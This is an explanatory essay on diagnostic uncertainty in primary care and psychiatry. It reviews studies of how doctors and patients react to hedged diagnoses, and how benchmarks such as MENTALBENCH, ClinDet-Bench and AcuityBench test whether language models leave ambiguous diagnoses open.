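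Doctors who dislike uncertainty may order too many tests. In *Facing uncertainty in primary care*, Dreher, Scharli and colleagues (2026) cite research that links this discomfort to more testing, which can produce false alarms and overdiagnosis. They interviewed 22 trainees in German general practice, and those new to the work tended to test and refer more. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), the same group interviewed 17 trainees about AI, and four described language models as a possible cause of excessive testing. One said that AI sometimes suggests far more diagnostic tests than necessary. These interviews show some trainees' concerns, but they don't measure how often models cause needless tests.

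The threshold model already rules out a test that cannot change the decision. Sometimes the best alternative is to wait. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) notes that most symptoms in primary care go away within three months and that a third may never have an explanation. The German trainees described "watchful waiting", in which the doctor tells the patient which warning signs to look for and schedules a follow-up appointment. For a mild complaint, this approach has few drawbacks and leaves the diagnosis open without more tests.

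When a model leaves a diagnosis open, it can still be specific about what it doesn't know. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) describes how hedging terms in clinical notes help convey the competing diagnoses and guide the next step. For example, "Bipolar disorder not excluded, ask about past mania" names a competing diagnosis and what to ask about next. A vague hedge such as "Many conditions can cause low mood" is true of nearly every depressed patient and gives a doctor nothing to act on.

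Patients often need a working diagnosis to get treatment or time off work, and some doctors think having one reassures them. For *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, researchers asked 36 doctors from five hospitals to explain four written cases with an uncertain diagnosis as they would to a typical patient. The doctors disagreed about what builds trust. One saw no point in mentioning that a scan could have missed something, because the patient would only go home worried. Others thought openness showed logical thinking, or that patients would lose trust if they later found out what the doctor had left out.

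A provisional diagnosis meets most of this need if the patient knows it is provisional. One of the German trainees tells patients that there is no sign of acute danger, the cause is still open, and they will watch it together and meet again. A language model can't promise a follow-up visit, so it has to tell the patient when to seek one and what should make them go sooner.

### Arguments for leaving it open

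The main danger of committing early is premature closure, in which the doctor stops looking for other explanations too soon. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, a review of the ethics of the subject, describes a study by Black of patients whose cancer was diagnosed late. Their general practitioners had often given them a harmless working diagnosis without mentioning what else it could be, and a patient who thinks the question is settled has less reason to come back. A study of late diagnoses cannot show how often such a working diagnosis is right, because it leaves out everyone whose complaint really was harmless.

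Doctors can revise an early diagnosis, but only if someone looks at the case again. A second opinion from a language model may make that less likely when it repeats the doctor's first idea. Eleven of the 17 trainees interviewed about AI said that it reduced their uncertainty, often by confirming what they already thought, while nine described a risk of false security. One noted that a leading question tends to get a matching answer. The interviews can't show whether the trainees' diagnoses got better or worse, but they suggest that a confident reply can lead a doctor to stop looking even when it adds no evidence.

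Committing can also lead to harmful treatment, such as an antidepressant for someone with unrecognised bipolar disorder. Untreated depression is dangerous too, especially in someone with thoughts of death, so the calculation should include both risks. The 2-point penalty for deferring assumes that a psychiatrist can see the patient soon. If the nearest appointment is four months away, the penalty might be 6 points, more than for committing. Asking would still score only 1.5, so a long waiting list is a much better reason to take a careful history than to guess.

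### How patients react to an uncertain doctor

If patients lose trust in a doctor who admits uncertainty, that is a drawback of leaving a diagnosis open. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, tested whether this happens with 111 adults in the UK. Each participant watched, in random order, two videos of the same consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed uncertainty about the diagnosis in one video and didn't mention it in the other.

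Seventy-one participants, or 64%, preferred the more uncertain doctor. That doctor's video also worried people more, by 1.14 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Trust, satisfaction, the doctor's perceived competence and the wish for further tests did not change significantly. The sample was older and better educated than the general public, and people may react differently when the symptoms are their own. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that admitting uncertainty destroys trust.

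How a doctor expresses uncertainty may matter more than the uncertainty itself. Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018), in *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 71 parents one of three versions of a case in which a doctor was unsure about a child's illness. The doctor either said "not sure", listed several possible diagnoses or named the most likely one. According to Dahm and colleagues' summary, parents given the "not sure" version trusted the doctor less, thought the doctor less competent and were less inclined to follow the advice than parents given the other two versions, which only implied uncertainty. This favours having a language model list possible diagnoses rather than only say it is unsure, although the study was small and 89% of the parents were women.

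Studies of ordinary practice give mixed results on how patients react to a doctor's uncertainty. Dahm and colleagues reviewed 19 studies from primary care. In a British survey of 66 general practitioners and 550 patients, phrases such as "I don't know" were associated with lower confidence in the doctor, but patients didn't mind a doctor looking something up. An American study of 100 doctors, with survey answers from 4,746 patients, found no link between expressing uncertainty and lower ratings. In a third study, 43 patients at a veterans' clinic were more satisfied with an uncertain doctor only when the doctor also gave information, spoke positively and treated them as partners. These are correlations, so other differences between the doctors could explain them.

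### How people use hedged answers from AI

A language model's hedge should make readers check the answers that are likely to be wrong, without putting them off the ones that are right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right exactly half the time. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers placed these phrases at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was correct.

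| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "There is uncertainty, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | not applicable | 74.2% |

The first-person hedge made people more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong AI answer raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right one lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. The gain was larger than the loss even though the hedges appeared at random, so hedges that appeared mainly on doubtful answers would probably help more.

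The first-person hedge also made people less keen to use the system, lowering their wish to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Even with hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Showing uncertainty as a number or a colour has worked less well. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a similar experiment with 192 people. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant difference. The shading increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw a score for each step opened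 the linked sources on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group that saw no uncertainty information.

One possible reason is that the model produced the scores itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such scores are often too confident. People may also take a more detailed display as evidence that someone has already done the checking. Both experiments used factual questions with a known answer and participants who were not doctors, so they don't show how a clinician would use a reply that keeps two diagnoses open and gives the fact that would decide between them.

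Doctors can also misread signs of certainty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and its help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians rejected incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The study didn't test hedged wording, but it suggests that doctors may give little weight to a model's "bipolar disorder not excluded" if the same reply also cites a guideline for treating major depression.

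## Building ambiguous cases by leaving out the deciding fact

To test whether a model leaves the right diagnoses open, researchers need cases that fit more than one diagnosis. Hospital records are an awkward source of such cases. In *MentalSeek-Dx*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 712 real psychiatric records and excluded every record with an incomplete workup, an ambiguous conclusion or more than one disorder. Two senior psychiatrists then labelled each remaining record independently. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.8. Some of that agreement probably comes from excluding records that psychiatrists would have disagreed on.

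The alternative is to write the case, so that the writer knows which fact is missing. *MENTALBENCH*, the source of the depression case, does this on a large scale.

### From the manual to 24,750 cases

The developers worked with a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist to turn DSM-5 into a graph, a network of linked entries. It contains 23 disorders, 84 symptoms and 23 symptom groups, such as "depressive episode", which specify how many symptoms are required and for how long. Another 87 entries each link two disorders with overlapping symptoms. Each of these gives a trigger for considering the second disorder, a key difference between the two, and a rule for deciding either way.

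For major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder, the trigger is manic symptoms, and the rule depends on whether the patient has ever had a manic episode.

Each case begins as a seed, a structured outline of symptoms and durations. The developers made five seeds for each of the 87 pairs and matched every seed with five patient profiles. A profile specifies the patient's age, gender, occupation and marital status, and the form each symptom takes. "Thoughts of death", for example, can mean a passive wish not to wake up or a detailed plan. Three language models, from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, each wrote the case as a patient's own account of about 150 to 200 words. That makes 87 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 6,525 ambiguous cases, called Type 3 in the benchmark.

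Type 4 uses the same seeds as the ambiguous cases but adds the deciding fact, once in favour of each disorder, so it has twice as many cases (13,050). The remaining 5,175 cases involve a single disorder. Type 1 cases are clinical summaries that meet every criterion, and Type 2 cases are patients' partial accounts.

The developers found no sign that language models do better on cases written by a model from their own family. GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on cases written by GPT, 36.7% on Gemini's and 36.0% on Qwen's, and the gaps for the other two models they checked were about as small.

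Every Type 3 or Type 4 question has four options, two of which are the competing disorders. The third shares an individual symptom with the target disorder but no symptom group, and the fourth shares no symptoms with it. In the depression case, the five-month duration rules out one of these two extra options, persistent depressive disorder, which requires two years of symptoms.

### Three versions of the depression case

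The table shows the ambiguous case and its two twins. The bipolar column follows the graph's rule for bipolar I disorder.

| | Ambiguous case | Resolved to depression | Resolved to bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | Four, for five months, with impairment | The same | The same |
| Manic symptoms | Present, not described | Present, but short of a manic episode | Present |
| Manic episode, now or in the past | Not stated | None, and no hypomanic episode either | Yes |
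| Reference answer | Major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder | Major depressive disorder | Bipolar I disorder |

The three versions could differ by a sentence or two in what the patient says. In the ambiguous version, the patient might say only, "Sometimes my head races and I can't stop talking." The patient with depression might add, "It's gone by the next day, and I've never had a longer spell of it," while the patient with bipolar disorder might add, "Two years ago it went on for ten days, I barely slept, and they kept me in hospital."

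The depression version does not fully settle the diagnosis, because the patient still has only four of the five symptoms required for a major depressive episode. Adding a fifth symptom to all three versions would fix this without affecting the ambiguity.

The benchmark's real twins also differ by more than the deciding fact, because the generating model writes each one from scratch. One published set, in which the competing diagnoses are schizophrenia and major depression with psychotic features, concerns a nurse with low mood, a strange smell that nobody else notices and a belief in a special power to heal. The smell and the belief are there every day in the schizophrenia version, whatever the nurse's mood, but disappear on a rare good day in the depression version. This deciding fact is well chosen, but the depression version also adds a feeling of complete worthlessness and changes the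 power to heal into a gift for predicting how patients will fare. If a model changes its answer, the cause may be those details rather than the deciding fact.

Sometimes the written case is not ambiguous. For the pair of schizophrenia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the trigger is a traumatic event, but the published example doesn't mention one. It describes a married patient who believes that a colleague is sending secret signs of affection and who sometimes feels insects crawling under the skin. The reference answer still includes PTSD, so a model that sensibly leaves it out loses the mark. The developers present this example as representative, but one example can't show how common the problem is.

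### The expert review

The psychiatrist and the psychologist also reviewed 220 finished cases, including one ambiguous case and one resolved case for each of the 87 pairs. They rated each case from 1 to 5 for natural language, clinical realism and diagnostic validity. The language and realism ratings were close to 5 throughout. For validity, the ambiguous cases averaged 4.20 from one expert and 4.02 from the other, compared with 4.70 and 4.61 for the resolved ones.

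The validity scale doesn't suit ambiguous cases. A 5 means the case fully supports the target diagnosis "without ambiguity", and a 4 means a reader could still interpret it as another disorder. A well-made ambiguous case should therefore get a 4, since a 5 would mean it isn't ambiguous. Some ambiguous cases received a 3, which means the case is closer to another disorder.

The experts also rated each case against its reference answer, and both had helped check the graph and the seeds. Their ratings are good evidence that the cases read like real patients, but much weaker evidence that a psychiatrist who had never seen the reference answer would reach the same two diagnoses.

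### Results by exact set match

The developers tested 22 models, all released in 2025 or earlier. They scored them by exact set match, which gives credit only when a model names all the diagnoses in the reference answer and no others. A model must therefore name both disorders on an ambiguous case and only the correct one on its resolved twin.

The last column of the table shows how often a model named the correct diagnosis in a resolved case but added at least one more. It is the share of cases in which the model's answer included the correct diagnosis, minus the exact-match score. The developers published that share for only six models.

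| Model | Ambiguous: exactly the right pair | Resolved: the right diagnosis alone | Resolved: the right diagnosis plus others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.0% | 77.7% | not published |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0% | 74.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.5% | 70.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 59.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 54.2% | 28.6% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.5% | 9.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55.4% | 2.5% | not published |

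Neither exact-match column means much alone. A model that always lists the two most similar disorders, without checking for the deciding fact, would score 100% on the ambiguous cases and 0% on the resolved ones. A model that always commits to one diagnosis would score 0% on the ambiguous cases, no matter how well it chooses. Qwen 3 8B comes close to always listing several diagnoses, and GPT-5-mini comes close to always committing to one. On the ambiguous cases alone, Qwen 3 8B would appear to be the most careful model in the table.

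Averaged across the two columns, each fixed habit can score 50%, but none of the 22 models reaches that. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest, at 47.5%.

The benchmark's overall score, which covers all four types, favours models that commit to one diagnosis, because only 26% of the cases have two correct answers. A model that never listed two diagnoses would still score 73.6% if it got every other case right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 62.7%.

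The last column shows how the models use the deciding fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right pair in 15.0% of ambiguous cases and added a needless diagnosis in 17.7% of resolved ones. The two rates are also nearly equal for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these models barely use the deciding fact to decide how many disorders to name. They do use it to choose between the disorders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named only the correct disorder in three quarters of resolved cases, while picking one of the two at random would be right half the time.

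The developers similarly found that models almost always include the correct diagnosis in a resolved case, and that their main failure is adding too many others. The models often confused major depression with bipolar disorder and with adjustment disorder, a milder reaction to a stressful event.

### Changing how many answers the model may give

To test whether the wording of the question caused the problem, the developers gave models the resolved cases with three different instructions. The first asked for the single most likely diagnosis, the second for one or more answers, and the third for every diagnosis consistent with the patient's presentation. The main results came from the second instruction.

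All the models did well when they had to choose a single answer and much worse with the other two instructions. The developers conclude that the models can recognise the right disorder but can't judge from the evidence how many diagnoses to name. This fits the pattern in the table, but the single-answer instruction gives away the number of diagnoses, so a model following it can't make the most common mistake, which is adding a second.

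The developers ran this experiment only on the resolved cases. It would have been more informative on the ambiguous ones, especially with the instruction to select every diagnosis consistent with the presentation, because the reference answer lists all of them. If that wording raised GPT-5-mini's score from 9% to, say, 60%, most of its apparent overconfidence would come from how it had interpreted the question.

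### "Consistent with" and "diagnosed"

The prompt for writing an ambiguous case requires that the patient "LACKS definitive criteria for either" disorder and that a definitive diagnosis be impossible. The reference answer then counts both disorders as correct. The model being tested has no option, such as unspecified mood disorder, for answering that neither is established yet.

The developers call this design "controlled ambiguity". The case includes the symptoms that the two disorders share and omits the evidence that would rule one of them out. The reference answer is the set of diagnoses that remain consistent with the case. On this account, the lack of definitive evidence for either disorder doesn't contradict the answer, because it is the reason both are listed. The answer is reasonable as a differential diagnosis with two entries.

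The difficulty is that the models did not get that question. The instruction to determine whether one or several diagnoses are "correct" has at least three readings:

| How the model reads the question | Best answer for the depression case |
|---|---|
| Which diagnoses could still turn out to be right? | Major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder |
| Which diagnoses does the evidence establish? | None, which the model cannot select |
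| Which diagnosis is most likely? | One of the two |

A model that picks only major depressive disorder may have overlooked bipolar disorder, treated the question as a request for its best guess, or treated the two disorders as mutually exclusive. Exact set match scores all three as zero. The low scores on ambiguous cases therefore give only an upper limit on how much the models overcommit, and the true figure could be much lower.

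A diagnosis should count as "consistent with" a case only if the case contains some specific evidence for it, as the manic symptoms are for bipolar disorder. Another published case gives both generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder as its reference answer, although nothing in the account describes a compulsion. For three or four months, a patient who runs a restaurant has worried about deliveries, money, a spouse's health and ageing parents, and has had tense, aching muscles. The patient says that no single worry dominates. If a diagnosis could be included merely because nobody had excluded it, almost every reference answer would be missing some diagnoses.

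The writing prompt also doesn't distinguish missing evidence from negative evidence. For one of the two disorders, it lets the generating model make the deciding evidence either vague or "explicitly shorter/absent". Bipolar disorder stays open if the patient never mentions how long the high moods last, but a patient who says they never last more than a day has given evidence against it.

Two questions would work better than one. For the depression case, the test could ask which of the four diagnoses could still prove correct once the history is complete, and then whether the evidence already establishes any of them. The right answers are "major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder" and "no". Asking both would distinguish a model that lists both disorders but wrongly treats a diagnosis as established from one that leaves out bipolar disorder.

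### "Unable to determine" as the correct answer

*ClinDet-Bench* avoids this dispute by including "Unable to determine" among the answers. A physician wrote its 94 cases around 16 clinical scoring systems, where simple arithmetic shows whether a missing item matters.

The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. High blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure and an age of 75 or over each add one point, and a previous stroke adds two. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Suppose nobody has recorded whether a patient has diabetes. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has 2 points, so the risk is high either way. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure but no heart failure or previous stroke has 1 point without diabetes and 2 with it, so we can't tell whether the risk is high. In general, a case is ambiguous when the lowest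 possible score is below the threshold and the highest possible score reaches it.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the incomplete cases that had a definite answer but only 11% of those that didn't. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on cases without a definite answer to 57%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a prompt that encouraged caution raised that score from 57% to 77%, while its score on cases with a definite answer stayed at 93%. For Llama 4 Maverick, the cautious prompt raised the score on cases without a definite answer from 64% to 86% but lowered the score on the others from 81% to 62%.

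The physician who analysed the errors found that in 102 of 125 wrong answers, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item and then reached a firm conclusion. In the depression case, the equivalent mistake is to assume the manic symptoms were mild because the patient mostly talks about feeling low.

*MENTALBENCH* lacks a useful kind of twin, an incomplete case in which the missing fact makes no difference to the diagnosis. The 80-year-old is one example, and the depression patient with a documented manic episode and an unknown appetite would be another. A model that withholds a diagnosis in these cases is reacting to missing information without taking into account whether it matters.

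### Training a model to notice missing evidence

In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from real clinical notes instead of invented patients. They selected 18 diseases in cardiology, endocrinology and hepatology and collected the official diagnostic criteria for each. They then removed the current diagnosis from every note, along with medication and discharge details where necessary.

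Language-model agents marked the passages in each note that counted as evidence for the criteria, and the researchers compared a sample of the results with human annotations. Half of the notes kept all their evidence. In the other half, the researchers masked some of the evidence and labelled the notes "uncertain". Experts reviewed the altered notes to make sure the masking had not changed the diagnosis.

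An uncertain note therefore has a single most likely diagnosis and a label showing that the evidence falls short of the criteria. In one example, the most likely diagnosis is acute liver failure. That diagnosis requires that the patient had no earlier cirrhosis, which the note doesn't establish, so a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis remains possible. The two conditions need different treatment. The patient's history of cirrhosis is the missing deciding fact here, as past mania is in the depression case.

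Zhou and colleagues used 17,057 notes to train four open models with 70 billion parameters each. They used low-rank adaptation, a method that takes little compute because it adjusts only a small number of added weights. The training combined four tasks: naming the diagnosis, explaining it, judging whether the evidence was sufficient, and explaining what was missing. They named the resulting models ConfiDx.

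Before training, the best of the four models recognised 5.7% of the uncertain notes. After training, the four recognised between 59.4% and 65.8%. Their scores for explaining what was missing were much lower, at 21% to 25%, up from about 2%. The trained models recognised on average 47.1% of uncertain notes on six diseases absent from the training data, and 49.7% of those from a second hospital.

These figures have the same weakness as the ambiguous column in the earlier table, because a model that labels every note uncertain would recognise 100% of the uncertain ones. Zhou and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines the share of uncertain notes that a model finds with the share of its "uncertain" labels that are right. Half of the notes are uncertain, so that same model would have an F1 of 0.67. ConfiDx scored 0.64 to 0.71 on familiar diseases, 0.57 at the second hospital and 0.50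 on the unseen diseases.

These scores imply that about 77% of the best model's warnings on familiar diseases were right. On unseen diseases, the averages imply about 53%, hardly better than the 50% that random warnings would achieve. This suggests that the warnings on unseen diseases carried little information, although the researchers describe the models as fairly robust on them.

The models' very low scores before training seem to come in large part from not having the right criteria at hand. The untrained models had to work out which disease's criteria to apply, and they named the right diagnosis only about a fifth of the time. In a separate test on published case reports, the researchers gave each model the correct diagnosis and its criteria. The untrained 70-billion-parameter models averaged 40%, five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, scored 45% to 65%, and ConfiDx scored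 80% to 90%. The main set had only 20 reports, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Medical experts assessed 200 notes with and without ConfiDx. The experts did better than the model alone on all four tasks. With its help, they improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and by 26.3% at explaining it, while their diagnoses hardly changed. The experts made their own diagnosis before seeing the model's comments on it, so the results don't show what happens when a doctor sees the model's answer first.

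### The same gap with four different labels

Some researchers remove the deciding evidence but keep the original answer. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rank the clues in 40 rare cases and then remove the strongest ones step by step. This produced five versions of each case, all with the same reference diagnosis. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, fell from 95.0% to 32.5% as the clues disappeared.

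That fall doesn't show how much of the problem lies with the model. Once the strongest clues are gone, a specialist might also decline to name the disease, and a model that does the same is responding appropriately. The versions would make good ambiguous cases if clinicians also recorded the point at which the original diagnosis stopped being the only reasonable one.

The depression case would have a different reference answer under each of these designs:

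| Design | Reference answer when the deciding fact is missing | Applied to the depression case |
|---|---|---|
| *MENTALBENCH* | Every diagnosis consistent with the evidence | Major depressive disorder and bipolar I disorder |
| *ClinDet-Bench* | "Unable to determine" | Unable to determine whether the patient meets the criteria for mania |
| Zhou and colleagues | The most likely diagnosis, with a warning and the unmet criterion | Major depressive disorder, uncertain because past mania is unknown |
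| Ajmal M. and colleagues | The diagnosis in the complete case | Bipolar I disorder, if the complete case included a manic episode |

The label from Zhou and colleagues is the closest to a useful clinical note because it contains the missing criterion. But unlike the two-part answer in *MENTALBENCH*, it doesn't require the model to name the competing diagnosis. A full reference answer for the depression case would list both disorders, state that neither is established and identify past mania as the fact to find out.

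### Checks for an ambiguous case

An ambiguous case needs a resolved version for each of its diagnoses. Ideally, the resolved versions are identical except for the sentence that contains the deciding fact, so that nothing else can explain a change in the model's answer. The scorer can then give credit only if the model gets the whole set right. A model can't succeed on that measure by always listing two diagnoses, which is wrong for the resolved versions, or by always committing to one, which is wrong for the ambiguous case. The published scores imply that GPT-5-mini was right on at most 9.0% of complete sets, and Qwen 3 8B on at most 2.5%.

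Experts who did not write the case should also read it without seeing the reference answer or the options, then write down which diagnoses remain open and what they would ask next. The case works if most of them list both major depression and bipolar disorder and ask about past mania, but it is lopsided if most list only depression. This is a risk in *MENTALBENCH* because the generating model is instructed that the additional symptoms should not dominate the account, and a reader may reasonably take a few faint manic symptoms for the restlessness of a depressed patient. Blind readers would also have noticed that the supposed PTSD case contains no trauma.

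Questions can also contain unintended clues, which are easiest to look for in the answer options. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical image questions, lists paired options and implausible distractors among the flaws that let people answer without the knowledge being tested. Both are risks when every question offers two similar disorders and at least one unrelated one. The standard check is to give a model the options without the case. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, does this with three models and takes a majority vote. It also has them guess the missing question, because reconstructing the question from the options is a more legitimate way to reach the answer than spotting the odd one out. If models often pick the right pair without the case, a high score on the ambiguous cases means little.

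The case itself can also contain hidden clues to the diagnosis, especially if the writer knew it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared different descriptions of the same emergency admissions. Four language models chose the right diagnostic group in 25.4% of cases when given information recorded mostly at or before arrival. They did so in 39.7% when given summaries in the style of existing benchmarks, which draw on notes written after the diagnosis. Deleting the names of diagnoses from both versions left the gap as wide as before. Part of the gap may be legitimate, since the arrival records lacked the history that a doctor would have taken at the bedside. Still, the choice of symptoms to mention can point to the answer even when the text never names it.

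When researchers make an ambiguous case by cutting evidence out of a finished record, the rest of the record may still lean towards the original diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing deleted words with a placeholder adds another cue. A model trained on masked notes might therefore learn to recognise the masking instead of comparing the evidence with the criteria, and it would then fail on a real note in which the doctor never asked about the deciding fact.

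*MENTALBENCH* plotted its ambiguous and resolved cases by similarity of meaning and found that the two kinds overlapped heavily, which makes an obvious difference in style unlikely. A stricter check is to delete the sentence with the deciding fact from each resolved twin and train a simple text classifier to tell what remains from the ambiguous cases. If the classifier does better than chance, the cases differ in a way their writers did not intend.

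## Using disagreement among doctors to identify ambiguous cases

Making a case ambiguous by leaving out a deciding fact requires a rule that makes the fact decisive, such as the rule that a manic episode rules out a diagnosis of major depressive disorder. Many medical judgements, such as how soon a patient should see a doctor, have no such rule. For these, researchers can have several doctors judge each case and keep the cases on which the doctors disagree. This also works for messages from real patients, since nobody has to design the ambiguity.

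Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, used this method to test judgements of urgency, not diagnosis. Their 914 cases come from five public datasets and include forum posts, messages to clinics, chatbot conversations and written vignettes. Each case gets one of four levels:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book a routine appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get an urgent clinic appointment in the next day or two
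- D: seek emergency hospital care immediately

### From five votes to an ambiguous case

Twenty emergency physicians took part, and five of them independently rated each case. A physician who found two neighbouring levels reasonable could choose both with a "boundary label" such as C/D.

To measure disagreement, the researchers compared every pair of votes on a case. The distance between two votes is the square of the number of levels between them, so it is 1 for neighbouring levels, 4 for two levels apart and 9 for A against D. A boundary label counts as whichever of its two levels is closer to the other vote. If the average distance over all pairs is above 0.75, the case is ambiguous. Here is how the rule treats some invented panels:

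| Votes | Average distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C/D, C/D, C/D, C/D, C/D | 0 | Consensus |
| C, C, C, D, D | 0.6 | Consensus |
| B, C, C, C, D | 1.0 | Ambiguous |
| A, C, C, C, C | 1.6 | Ambiguous |

A 3–2 split between neighbouring levels therefore counts as consensus, but one vote two levels away from the other four makes a case ambiguous. All 217 ambiguous cases have votes at least two levels apart. In 70 of them, the votes range from A to D, so one physician would have kept the patient at home and another would have sent them to an emergency department.

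Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.041 for the ambiguous cases, 0.863 for the other 450 cases that the panel rated, and 0.545 across all 667 rated cases. Some of the gap between the two groups was inevitable, because the researchers sorted the cases by how much the physicians disagreed.

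The consensus group's 697 cases include 247 that the researchers added using urgency labels from the original datasets. The panel never voted on those 247, so its members might have disagreed on some of them.

Before the rating began, the researchers also removed 68 cases with too little information for a defensible judgement, such as one whose only detail was that an infant had been crying for two hours. Removing them makes sense for a benchmark of urgency levels, but they would have been useful for testing whether a model asks for more information when it needs to.

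### Ambiguity without disagreement

The share of doctors who choose a diagnosis can differ from the probability they assign to it. Suppose ten psychiatrists read the depression case, and each thinks major depressive disorder is 60% likely and bipolar I disorder 40% likely. If they may name only one diagnosis, all ten will name major depressive disorder. A method that looks for split votes would miss this case, even though every psychiatrist has serious doubts.

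Boundary labels partly solve this problem by letting a doctor record that two answers are reasonable. But when all the doctors choose the same boundary label, they agree, so the case goes into the consensus group. *AcuityBench* has 170 such cases. They resemble the depression case more closely than the 217 "ambiguous" ones do, because a careful expert would say that both answers remain open. On these cases, the models' usual answer was one of the two accepted levels 74% to 91% of the time.

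Researchers who want ambiguous diagnostic cases should let each doctor name more than one diagnosis, then keep both the cases on which the doctors disagree and those on which they agree that more than one diagnosis is plausible.

### Two ways to measure the distance from a panel

When doctors disagree, the reference answer can be the distribution of their votes instead of a single label. Linzmayer and colleagues counted a vote on the boundary between two levels as half a vote for each. They then asked each model for its answer five times per case, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and compared the distribution of its answers with that of the doctors' votes.

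A hypothetical panel votes A, B, C, C and D, which gives a distribution of 20% A, 20% B, 40% C and 20% D. The table compares this distribution with four possible sets of model answers.

| Five answers from the model | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, C, C, D | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| C every time | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| B every time | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| D every time | 0.42 | 1.4 |

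The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have no answer in common. The order of the levels doesn't affect it. One panel member in five chose B and one in five chose D, so a model that always answers B gets the same result as one that always answers D.

The Wasserstein distance does depend on the order of the levels. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the four levels, the distance is the amount of sand that has to move, multiplied by the number of levels it moves. To turn "C every time" into the panel's distribution, 20% of the sand moves two levels to A, 20% moves one level to B and 20% moves one level to D, for a distance of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. Starting from "D every time", the distance is 1.4, because most of the sand has to move further. The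 largest possible distance is 3.

The Wasserstein distance suits urgency levels because they are ordered, so confusing A with D is worse than confusing C with D. Diagnoses have no such order, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the natural choice for a panel divided between major depression, bipolar disorder and an anxiety disorder, although it treats every confusion as equally serious.

### How 12 models compared with the physicians

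The researchers tested 12 models in April 2026, and the table shows seven of them. The "Clear cases" column covers the 527 consensus cases with a single correct level, and the other columns cover the 217 ambiguous cases.

| Model | Clear cases correct | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein | Panel's middle vote changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 0.266 | 0.899 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 0.252 | 0.957 | 34.7% |
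| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 0.255 | 0.884 | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 0.277 | 0.858 | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 0.245 | 0.816 | 34.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 0.246 | 0.816 | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 0.321 | 0.925 | 36.4% |

No model came close to the physicians' distribution. The averages over all 12 models were 0.270 and 0.882, similar to those for "C every time" in the invented example. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are more concentrated than expert opinion.

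Some of the distance comes from the small number of answers. Even a model that in the long run gave each answer exactly as often as the invented panel did would have an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.43, because five answers rarely come out in the right proportions. The real distances are roughly twice that, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

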